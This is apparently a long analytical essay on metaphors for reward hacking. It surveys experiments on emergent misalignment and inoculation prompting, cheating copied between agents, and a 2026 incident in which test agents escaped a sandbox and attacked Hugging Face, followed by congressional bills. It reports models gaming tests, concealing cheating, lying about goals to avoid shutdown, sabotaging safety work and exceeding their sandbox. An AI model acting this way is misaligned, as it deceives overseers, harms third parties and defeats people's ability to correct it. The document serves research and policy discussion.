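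The starting odds should also depend on what the developer has done about cheating. A developer that has repaired its graders and retrained the model has reason to start well below 50%. One that has only penalised the cheating it noticed, as in Google's accidental experiment, should probably start higher.

The example of a human student makes it easy to miss another possibility, which is that training may have removed the habit of cheating from the kinds of task it covered and left it intact elsewhere. Such a model isn't honest in general, but it isn't hiding anything either, so a better monitor on the familiar tests would find nothing. To detect the remaining cheating, testers would have to try tasks unlike the ones used in training.

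### Outside examiners and secret tests

People who accept the student metaphor already know how schools deal with cheating, and much of that applies to AI. For example, schools don't let pupils mark their own exams. InternetUA reports that most public information about the safety of AI models comes from the companies that make them. Gray Swan presents its comparison as an independent alternative.

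An outside examiner still needs time and access. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of written reasoning because it couldn't see all of their reasoning. It also reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking for cheating by hand is slow, and AISI worries that evaluators under pressure to keep up with new releases won't have time to do it properly.

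Secret tests are the other familiar remedy, but they added very little to detection in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025). The study gave agents programming problems in a setting where it was easy to write the expected answers into the code or edit the test files. It looked for hacks with secret tests, an AI judge and a check for edited files, and compared the results with human review. The judge was highly effective in clear cases.

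One reason may be that a failed secret test is ambiguous, since code that passes the visible tests and fails the secret ones could be a hack or an honest attempt with a bug. Secret tests are more promising during training, where nobody needs to know which it was. Code that works only on the visible tests gets no reward either way, so it becomes less common. Developers would have to keep the secret tests out of the agent's reach, and those tests would then be the proxy for correct code, with whatever gaps they contain.

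*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the exam room. It argues that benchmark designers should make their tests secure from the start, and it identifies eight recurring kinds of flaw. The paper's program, BenchJack, uses coding agents to look for ways of cheating on a benchmark, so that its designers can close the gaps before anyone relies on the scores. AISI's impossible test illustrates the value of this security. The institute says the model's attempt on AISI's systems could have succeeded if they had been less secure.

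### Marks that change the student

The cheating student does well on several of the six questions. The story makes the **goal gap** clear, because everyone knows that a mark may not reflect what a pupil has learned. The **flawed grader** is also easy to see, since somebody wrote the test and somebody marks it. The story conveys **knowledge and hiding** better than the genie, Midas or the coins by the roadside, because listeners expect a cheat to know the rules and keep quiet. This leads them to ask how anyone would find out, which AISI's and METR's findings show is the right question for some current models.

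The metaphor of the cheating student leaves out the pressure of training. In the usual telling, the student arrives at the exam already tempted and decides to cheat, and the school has no part in it. But a language model that games tests may have learned to do so because its graders repeatedly gave full marks for it. A closer comparison would be a school that gives out the answer key by mistake, praises everyone who uses it, and is then surprised when they cheat on the final exam.

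Krakovna and colleagues' original version, with homework, is better here because homework is meant to change the student, as training changes the model. An exam only measures the student, and AISI's tests likewise left the models unchanged. Making a test harder to cheat on gives a more accurate score, but changing the model's habits requires fixing what its training rewarded. AISI similarly calls training models not to cheat the more fundamental fix, but warns that it may not be easy, since the behaviour has been known for more than a year.

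The student story leads listeners to expect, roughly, that someone who cheats in one place will be dishonest in another. Experiments have found that learning to cheat in training can change how a model behaves in other situations, though the reasons have little to do with a schoolchild's character.

The school story is a poor guide to human responsibility. Its teachers and examiners are mainly people the student deceives, whereas an AI company trains the model, writes many of the tests, publishes the marks and sells the model's services. If the model cheats its way to a better mark, the company benefits until somebody notices. The school story also has no obvious role for a person who can switch off the safeguard. Ward, who follows the story from chess to incidents at real companies, argues that a person could do so at every stage.

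### Whether it is fair to call it cheating

The best argument for the word "cheating" is that the models now have rules to break. The robot arm that flipped the Lego block had only a score and no instructions to disobey, but the models in AISI's tests could read what was out of bounds. The legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) quotes AISI's definition and adds, "Sounds like cheating to me." "Loophole" is too mild for an agent that does what its instructions expressly forbid.

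Calling reward hacking "cheating" also warns people, faster than any technical term would, that a program fixed by an agent may pass a test and still not work. Nor does the word always imply a mind. People say that a card trick cheats the eye without meaning that the cards intend to deceive.

However, calling a person a cheat normally implies guilt, which depends on what the person understood and chose. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp an object from human ratings. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding it. This fooled the human evaluator, but there is no need to suppose that the hand had any notion of an evaluator, since positions that looked right on camera had earned better ratings.

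Language models are a harder case. When a model writes that an action might be cheating and then takes it, there is more evidence of cheating than a high score alone. There is less evidence when the model sincerely takes a forbidden action to be allowed. AISI's label and percentage cover both cases. Its definition also includes shortcuts that a task "should not" permit, which the examiner has to judge. Krakovna and colleagues concede that nobody has an objective way to separate undesirable tricks from welcome inventions, which lie on a spectrum. The word "cheating" is easiest to justify when the rule was written down and the model had read it.

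Ward writes that "nothing malfunctioned" when the chess-playing models edited the board, because they pursued their objective by a route that nobody meant to leave open. Two sentences later, Ward calls it "cheating at chess". Both descriptions can be true. Editing the board breaks the rules of chess, whatever the player is, and the people who told a model to win an unwinnable game and left the board file open to it had a large part in what happened.

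Calling a model a cheat causes trouble when people treat the word as a diagnosis. They will naturally want to discipline the model, and Google's training run shows how discipline aimed at the wrong thing can teach a model to stay silent. "The model took a shortcut that its instructions ruled out" describes the same event without suggesting a remedy, but it is too long for a headline. A writer who prefers the shorter word can add, as AISI did, that it implies no intent and that the habit depends heavily on how the developer trained the model.

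## The cheat whose character goes bad

In a common account of reward hacking, a model that learns to cheat on small tasks goes on to lie, commit sabotage and do worse, much as people often expect a petty thief to become a serious criminal. Researchers have tested this idea by teaching models to cheat and then checking what else changes.

### Harmless cheating and what followed

In 2024, Anthropic tested whether models that had learned mild forms of gaming, such as praising a user's bad poem, would escalate to rewriting their own reward when they got the chance. They did so rarely, in 45 of 32,768 attempts (about one in 730), but a comparable model without that training never did it in 100,000 attempts.

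*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, August 2025) trained four models to imitate harmless cheating. Its dataset contained over a thousand short examples of an assistant gaming the stated criterion for a small job, such as writing a poem or a simple function. The models then gamed unfamiliar tasks too, and preferred graders who knew less. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown. Yudelson and Ivanov point out in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that only some of the models misbehaved in ways that went beyond hacking.

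Another experiment was closer to the case of the petty thief. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 to cheat on invented tasks where cheating did only minor harm, such as a wrong forecast that leaves someone out in the rain. After the training, its rate of successful cheating rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where cheating did serious harm. But all the tasks had a similar structure, which probably made it easier for the habit to carry over to the more harmful ones.

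### One line of instructions

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. "Emergent misalignment" means broad misconduct that appears after training on something narrow. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to fool a testing program, such as making it stop early and report success. They then used rewards to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, where those tricks worked.

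When the model learned to hack, its scores on the researchers' tests of other misconduct rose sharply, although nobody had trained it to do any of those things. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that, when asked about its goals, the model reasoned that admitting its aim of hacking Anthropic's servers would get it shut down, and wrote a friendly lie instead. When the researchers asked for help with code for their safety study, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on human ratings made it behave well in chat but not in programming.

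The researchers then repeated the training with different instructions. When the instructions strictly forbade reward hacking, the model learned to hack anyway, and the wider misconduct was worst. When they allowed hacking, the model hacked in over 99% of attempts, but the wider misconduct fell by 75–90%. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting, and Anthropic uses it in training Claude as a backstop against hacks the company fails to detect.

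This result matters for anyone choosing a metaphor because the same tricks on the same tasks had very different consequences depending on how the researchers had described the tricks to the model.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can act as two characters, one obedient and one defiant, and starts out 99% likely to act as the obedient one. If the instructions forbid hacking, the obedient character hacks 1% of the time and the defiant one 90%. If they allow it, the obedient character hacks 80% of the time and the defiant one still hacks 90% of the time. Each time a hack earns a reward, training strengthens each character in proportion to how likely it was to produce that hack.

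| Instructions | Defiant at the start | After one rewarded hack | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking forbidden | 1% | 48% | almost 100% |
| Hacking allowed | 1% | 1.1% | 3% |

A hack is strong evidence of defiance if it was forbidden, but almost no evidence of anything if it was permitted. Real training doesn't carry out this calculation, and a model needn't contain two distinct characters. But Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, suggest a similar mechanism, in which a model generalises from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model".

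The calculation also predicts that permission works best when it makes an obedient model very likely to hack. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in *Inoculation Prompting*, where they trained models to imitate examples of bad behaviour. Instructions that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training were usually better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. The method was sensitive to wording, however. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's answer was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

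### Edmund, Mafia and the word "evil"

Anthropic's summary of its study compares the model to Edmund in Shakespeare's *King Lear*, an illegitimate son who decides to be as "base" as society calls him. It explains the permission result with the party game Mafia, in which players lie to each other and nobody thinks worse of them afterwards.

In the Edmund story, a man takes on the character his label implies, and the calculation suggests something similar for a model that hacks against instructions. In Mafia, the players agree that a lie doesn't count against anyone. The Edmund comparison fits less well in one respect, because he has a grievance, which he explains to the audience, whereas training can strengthen a pattern of behaviour in a model without one.

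Journalists mostly portrayed the model as a simpler villain. Futurism's *Anthropic Researchers Startled When an AI Model Turned Evil* also claimed in its headline that the model "Told a User to Drink Bleach". The user's sister had already drunk some, and the model replied that people who drink small amounts are usually fine, which was dangerous advice but not an instruction to drink bleach. Futurism correctly defended "evil" as the researchers' own word, since one of them, Monte MacDiarmid, had told *Time* that the model was "quite evil in all these different ways".

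CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* alludes to *Breaking Bad*, the television series about a chemistry teacher who becomes a drug lord. The full headline adds "if you teach it to cheat", which indicates that someone taught the model to do so. But the article doesn't clearly distinguish the experimental model from Anthropic's product, and it says that prompts confused the model's "sense of right and wrong". It also reports that the model turned down a hacking group's offer to free it because the risk of getting caught was too high.

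Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) used the word "evil" three months before this study, for a model trained on insecure code, which is a different fault from reward hacking. The word conveys how alarming some of the answers were, but it makes the permission result hard to understand, because people don't expect an evil person to reform when a line in his instructions changes.

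Such stories may also affect the models. According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, Anthropic has blamed some misbehaviour mainly on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and thinks stories about well-behaved AI may help correct it.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried something similar for reward hacking. They generated about 56,000 documents that presented it as a useful way to find faults in tests. One retold the story of OpenAI's boat race as the start of a success in AI safety. After training on these documents, Llama-3.3-70B spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debate. Yet when the researchers then trained it to hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. In the same setting, instructions that permitted hacking during training did prevent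 the misalignment from spreading.

### Cheats that stay petty

Other attempts to reproduce the spread have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI repeated Anthropic's experiment with openly available models in March 2026. The models hacked consistently, but they did not consistently misbehave in other ways. In one test, an AI trading assistant can gain influence by inventing evidence that a human manager broke the rules. One small model framed the manager in 65% of runs, but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of cases on three other tests. The effect of permission was less clear than in Anthropic's study. The researchers also had to repair some of Anthropic's tests, which had counted small models' gibberish or confusion as misconduct.

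Yudelson and Ivanov found that two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, learned to hack with almost no wider misconduct. They trained the models on a varied set of hackable programming tasks without telling them about the hacks beforehand. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it hacked a task. The hacking carried over to some new tasks, including Palisade's chess test, but scores for misconduct such as sabotage and deception stayed near zero. Telling a model partway through training that hacking was evil didn't cause wider misconduct either. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a bad character. The models aren't simply immune to broad misalignment, since both can develop it when trained to imitate insecure code.

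Anthropic later trained a large model on 80 production environments it knew were hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy. This behaviour is too dangerous to call petty cheating, but it looks more like a fixation on scores than a villain's general turn to evil.

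Human character is a poor guide to these patterns. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no harmful answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Explicitly allowing bad behaviour in training can create a similar trigger. In some experiments, prompts that resembled the original permission brought the misconduct back, even when they meant the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up small-scale and artificial, but they point out that bad examples that enter real training data, by accident or because someone planted them, are also mixed with good ones.

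### A colleague's accepted shortcut

Cheating can also spread between models, as it might between coworkers. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. Vaid instructed agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it.

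Ninety-four percent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The teams in that comparison built up their own records, so part of the gap may be due to some problems being easier to cheat on. When Vaid controlled the number of cheats in the record, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the same OpenAI model and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

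Labels mattered here as well. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that auditors had later overturned the approval. But when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents apparently learned a working method from the record and also treated it as a kind of permission. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record carried no label, but 82% cheated if it showed the cheat as accepted.

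Approval increased cheating in Vaid's study, while in Anthropic's it improved the rest of the model's behaviour. These results are compatible, because permission can make an act more common and also make it less likely to corrupt other behaviour. Vaid's agents also received mixed messages, because their instructions still forbade what the record approved.

They didn't go bad in any lasting way, either. No training took place, so the models never changed. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. An office with bad habits is a closer comparison than a corrupted person, because a new employee who hasn't seen the others at work mostly follows the rules.

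Resistance to copying is also not a fixed trait of one company's models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained some agents to hack and gave those agents' code to others as reference. After ten examples of one hack, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks in 85% of its submissions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in less than 1%, the reverse of Vaid's pattern. In some chains of agents, the comments justifying the hack became more persuasive as the code passed from one agent to the next.

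### Who left the till open

This is the first story to centre on **spread to other behaviour**. It also comes closer to describing **training pressure** than the genie or Midas does, because people think of character as formed by repeated acts. It leads listeners to expect **knowledge and hiding**, which fits the model that lied about its goals but not Kimi, which never wrote that it was going to cheat.

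The story usually begins after the model first cheats, so it leaves out the **goal gap** and the **flawed grader**. In these experiments, researchers chose or built tasks with known loopholes, and several taught the model the tricks beforehand. They had good reasons, since waiting for a model to find a loophole can be slow and costly. But a reader who hears only that a model "turned evil" will miss the loophole and the **human responsibility** for leaving it there.

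A moral reading also suggests forbidding cheating more sternly, but in Anthropic's experiment, stern warnings without a repaired grader produced the worst results. The idea of corruption also suggests permanent damage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found more deception in models trained to cheat on coding problems, but it reports that a little further training easily corrects the kind of misalignment it mainly studied. The fishing trip is a reason to check such a fix in many settings.

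### Small cheats as early warnings

If minor cheating leads to major misconduct, developers should record and report minor cases before anything serious happens. Anthropic's study gives this policy some support, because hacking and wider misconduct appeared together. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) proposes looking inside a model, before any hacking is visible, for signs that it has learned how its proxy can be exploited. Yudelson and Ivanov's results count against treating every cheat as a step toward serious misconduct, since many reports would concern models that never do anything worse.

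The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, already includes such early signs in its public incident monitor. One entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), describes an experiment in which AI agents discovered ways to hack rewards. Software wrote the summary, and the monitor carries a notice that its contents don't represent the OECD's official views, so the entry is weak evidence of official support. To argue from this metaphor, an official would have to propose that companies report small cheats because they lead to large ones.

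Companies have a practical reason to look for early signs. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A useful report of a minor cheat would also include any instructions the model had about cheating and whether the grader rewarded the cheat. A bare count of cheats would leave out this context, even though in Anthropic's experiment a model that hacked against orders was far more likely to misbehave elsewhere than one that hacked with permission.

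## The rogue agent and the 2026 hearings in Congress

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to store and share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack. Some of them got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to try to score well without solving the test's tasks.

According to Liu, METR's president, Chris Painter, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them ended up exchanging messages, and about 700, or 7% of those launched, took part in the attack.

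Some accounts described the agents as looking for the answer key. BOOM's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that stealing the answers was easier than solving the questions. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had expected to find the same. But *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) quotes her conclusion that the agents had found a way to get the answer to any task in the benchmark. Painter called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that larger goal. The agents were more like a student who has found out how the school produces all its answer sheets than one who steals a single sheet.

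Reporters, legislators and researchers were, unusually, all describing the same case of reward hacking, so it is possible to compare their words and check whether different words came with different remedies.

### One break-in, several stories

The mildest metaphor was cheating. TechSpot wrote that what first sounded like an AI cheating on a test turned out to involve hundreds of agents working together. Painter also spoke of cheating, and said the agents had spent days trying to conceal it. The metaphor conveys the motive, since students cheat to get better marks. It also makes the harm sound small, because cheating on a test doesn't usually involve breaking into another institution.

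Other people told the story as a breakout. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing the week after the disclosure, Senator Maria Cantwell said that the model "broke out of the sandbox", the sealed test environment. An opinion piece on the website of Rep. Lieu's office described AI models escaping their cages. The Axios article *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) ran beneath a drawing of a tiny robot breaking out of a chat box. People who hear about a breakout ask whether the containment was strong enough, and they may never learn what the agents were trying to do outside the sandbox.

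OpenAI's account was the closest to the genie metaphor. According to BOOM, the company's position was that the models were doing what they were told. The story of the enchanted broom is similar, since nobody rebels and the fault lies in the order. Schneier and Raghavan proposed their genie coefficient the same summer to measure this kind of gap between what people ask for and what they mean, but their *Guardian* essay about it still had "Go Rogue" in the title.

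The genie metaphor doesn't fit the concealment well, since the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" doesn't hide the water it carries. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, testified that the AIs "knew that what they were doing was out of scope". He adds in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that these models had been through some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests.

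Reporters quoted "unprecedented" more than any other word in OpenAI's disclosure. The company also stressed that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research prototype was mainly responsible, TechSpot reports. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, later wrote of "a new chapter in AI capabilities", according to Semafor. Neither description indicates who was at fault, and both are hard to reconcile with a remark that *Time* attributed to an OpenAI staff member, that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while".

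Headlines differed in how they assigned blame. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) names the company, but a hurried reader could think OpenAI was the victim. Axios named only the actual victim, in "Hugging Face breach". Reuters put "rogue" in quotation marks in its headline, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), but dropped them in the opening sentence and reported as fact that an AI system had "gone rogue during testing".

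### The dispute over "rogue"

Glyn Moody, who wrote the post quoting Cotra for the technology blog Techdirt, called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good clickbait and obscures many important issues. Later in the post, Moody describes agents that pressed each other to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and admits that it is hard to find words for this that don't sound human. This admission weakens a general objection to human-sounding language, but not Moody's specific objection to "rogue".

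A rogue has stopped serving whoever he used to serve, but these agents were in a sense still working on their test, and went to absurd lengths to do it. The word "rogue" does suggest **knowledge and hiding**, which investigators found here, and **spread to other behaviour**, because people expect a rogue to misbehave in more than one way. It doesn't suggest the **goal gap**, the **training pressure** or the **flawed grader**. Someone who heard only that 700 agents had gone rogue would not guess that a score was involved, and would look for the cause in the agents' loyalties.

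METR had already given "rogue" a narrower meaning. In the months before the incident, it published a report on the most capable models inside four AI companies. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at those companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without people knowing. Agents could meet that definition while trying to get a high test score. Moody rejects "rogue" for this too, but the word is easier to defend when it refers to what people know rather than to whose side a machine is on.

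In Congress, the word "rogue" mostly didn't excuse OpenAI, and the senators who used it were among the company's harshest critics. The word might have been expected to shift blame away from the company, as "rogue trader" can help a bank avoid discussing its supervision.

### Two days to a kill switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after the disclosure. Lieu wrote on X that the bill addressed "an advanced AI model that has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". The remedy closely fits this image, because if a machine has escaped, somebody needs the power to stop it.

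Under the bill, AI companies would have to build the means to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use these controls after consulting the director of national intelligence and the Commerce secretary. According to Politico, the possible triggers include at least ten deaths, at least $100 million in economic damage, an AI's attempts to conceal its capabilities or evade shutdown, and "loss-of-control scenarios". Reuters describes such a scenario as a risky action that the developer did not intend. This description is broad enough to cover a good deal of reward hacking, even when the model is not rebelling against its developer.

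The bill would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue. The Next Web reports fines of $2 million a day for having no kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. At the maximum rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's AI revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

The Act probably would not have enabled the government to stop the attack on Hugging Face, because Homeland Security could not have ordered a halt to something it didn't know about. Hugging Face's own reconstruction, cited by TechSpot, dates the attackers' actions from 9 to 13 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part eight days after they ended. The bill's duties to report incidents and preserve forensic records, which Rep. Lieu's office describes, might have done more. They could shorten the delay next time or at least help investigators afterwards. OpenAI could also have stopped its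 own test, but someone would have had to decide to do so.

"Rogue" was one of several images used in the debate. Supporters also compared the kill switch to car brakes, reasoning that brakes allow cars to go fast. That comparison supports the bill without implying that AI is disloyal. Anyone can also defend the bill without a metaphor, by arguing that a government should be able to stop software that is causing serious harm.

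The government had just done something similar. In June, after researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off access to that model and another. The sponsors also cited this episode and complained that officials had used the law "awkwardly". The demand for a clear shutdown power therefore came partly from a case in which no model had escaped human control.

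The term "kill switch" also caused political trouble. Politico reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. Foreign governments were worried that Washington could turn off the models they relied on. The term suggested to Americans that people would stay in control of AI, but it made governments abroad concerned about who would have that control.

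### Audits, and a bill that was already written

On the same day, six House members from both parties proposed a bill that would send the most powerful models to independent security auditors. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors and create a new post to oversee AI security, Reuters reports.

The cheating student is the metaphor that best fits outside checks, since schools use outside examiners. But the people who asked for such checks mostly used a different metaphor. Cantwell told the Commerce Committee about a breakout and then explored the need for a strong federal testing apparatus. Lieu's side started from much the same picture and wanted a kill switch. The breakout metaphor can be used to argue either for testing how well AI systems are contained or for being able to shut down one that escapes.

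Senator Mark Warner used the incident to argue for measures he already supported. Before the disclosure, he had proposed requiring AI companies to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing. Afterwards he said that the incident was "precisely why" such testing was necessary. On the day of the disclosure he also introduced the AI AGENT Act, citing Hugging Face in support. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that he had released a draft on 29 June. The bill's full name includes the words "Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer", which do not suggest that it was written to address rogue agents.

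### Two letters to Sam Altman

In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September, Blumenthal (2026) described agents that looked for "opportunities to cheat on performance tests" while coordinating a "rogue operation". The letter uses "rogue" eight times and "cheat" once. By coincidence, Moody's post against the word appeared the same day.

Blumenthal's letter uses the word "rogue" often, but it calls for mandatory independent audits of the kind his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require, rather than the kill switch the metaphor might suggest. He based his case for audits on OpenAI's conduct. The company had reportedly set the terms of METR's investigation and given it data from only one week. It had then released GPT-6 Astra, a model it acknowledged was "less monitorable". He could have made this argument without the words "rogue" or "cheat". His questions also concern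 the company's conduct, including when its safety committee learned of the breaches and whether the board rejected any of the committee's advice.

Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, also wrote to Altman, with 16 questions due by 1 October. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* quotes the letter's demand for details of "AI models going rogue". Hawley called only the company "reckless", because its researchers had not taken more drastic action once they knew what the agents were doing. His letter therefore uses the rogue metaphor but still blames people, which assigns responsibility more accurately than the metaphor does alone.

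### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee made the most official use of the word "rogue" when it put it in the title of a hearing. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) is the record of that hearing, which was subtitled "Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Altman declined to attend, and OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before.

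The title covered cases that had little in common. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial control systems, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system steered a human attacker towards the utility's control network and tried thousands of passwords, but the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The AI was serving its user, a criminal. Calling it rogue confuses a tool used by a criminal with an agent that nobody told to attack, and the two problems need different remedies. Gaudette asked for better information sharing and a clear federal contact for operators under attack. These measures would help in either case but wouldn't change how a company trains or scores its models.

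Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, spoke of "scheming", in which models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals, and called the recent incidents "warning shots". LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that he wanted "embedded evaluations", where independent researchers get the same access as employees and test models throughout development. He also asked for written reasoning that people can read. His remedies came closest to those suggested by the metaphor of the cheating student, since he was in effect arguing that checks should begin well before the final exam.

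Kokotajlo compared METR's restricted investigation to a visit to Jurassic Park in which the inspector may ask about one dead worker but not about the other dinosaur escapes. This is another breakout story, but here the proposed remedy was transparency. The film suits that purpose better than most monster stories because its audience knows that the people who built the park are responsible for the escapes.

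Hawley called AI agents products instead. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He argued that if a company recklessly makes a product that shuts down a bank or crashes a hospital's emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible. He mocked AI executives who announce that "our product is out of control" and then disclaim responsibility for it.

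### Agent, employee or product

The choice of noun matters in court. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident, the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

A criminal case that could work against an employee fails when the hacker is an AI agent. Under the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. An employee who breaks into another company's servers knows those facts. An AI agent is not a person and can't be charged, and no human at OpenAI told it to attack. Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson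 that he would not be looking at a charge under existing law.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, thinks companies can't keep using this defence. The first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it didn't know they would, but no company can say that after the fourth case. This is a fair point about what companies know in general, though a prosecutor might still have to connect that knowledge to a particular break-in.

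When a machine is treated as a product, its intent doesn't matter. Depending on the rule, an injured person has to show that the product was defective or that its maker was careless, and that this caused the harm. Ohm told the senators that state negligence and product liability law could already apply to AI companies, as could the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair and deceptive practices. He wanted Congress to go further and impose strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, for AI agents that kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

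Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the hacking law to cover both operators and developers, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the bill. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

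| Rule | What someone must show | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking law as it stands | A defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised | Hard, since nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill, for developers | The developer knew or should have known the agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | OpenAI was measuring that ability, so the argument would be about the safeguards |
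| Strict liability as Ohm proposed it | An AI agent caused death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure | Hugging Face would have to count as critical infrastructure |

The bill keeps the criminal penalties of the employee story but bases them on the company's state of mind, and carelessness can be enough to meet its "should have known" standard. Murphy said that executives might go to prison. The strictest rule in the table might not apply to the incident that prompted the discussion.

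All three rules concern what the agent did and what people knew. None mentions how the company scored its models in training, although a court might consider that under "reasonable safeguards". A developer that had rewarded agents for beating tests by any available means would look careless. Unlike a kill switch, fear of such a finding could give companies a reason to fix their graders.

### Two races

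Several senators used a different metaphor, that of a race between the United States and China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. Rick Scott of Florida insisted that the United States stay competitive. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place", because safeguards at home might put American companies behind if China set no similar limits.

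Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted the premise. He asked whether China's government, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would really let rogue agents run wild in its own economy. The question deserved an answer based on evidence about Chinese policy, but according to accounts of the hearing, nobody gave one. China might well restrict agents at home and still compete hard to build them.

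Kokotajlo also described a race, but between Anthropic and OpenAI. He estimated from recent figures that each company spends around half its computing power on AI research and development, and he wanted to reduce that to something like 10%. Congress can slow two American companies at once but can't slow China, so Kokotajlo could use the race metaphor to argue for slowing down while Ernst used it to argue for going on.

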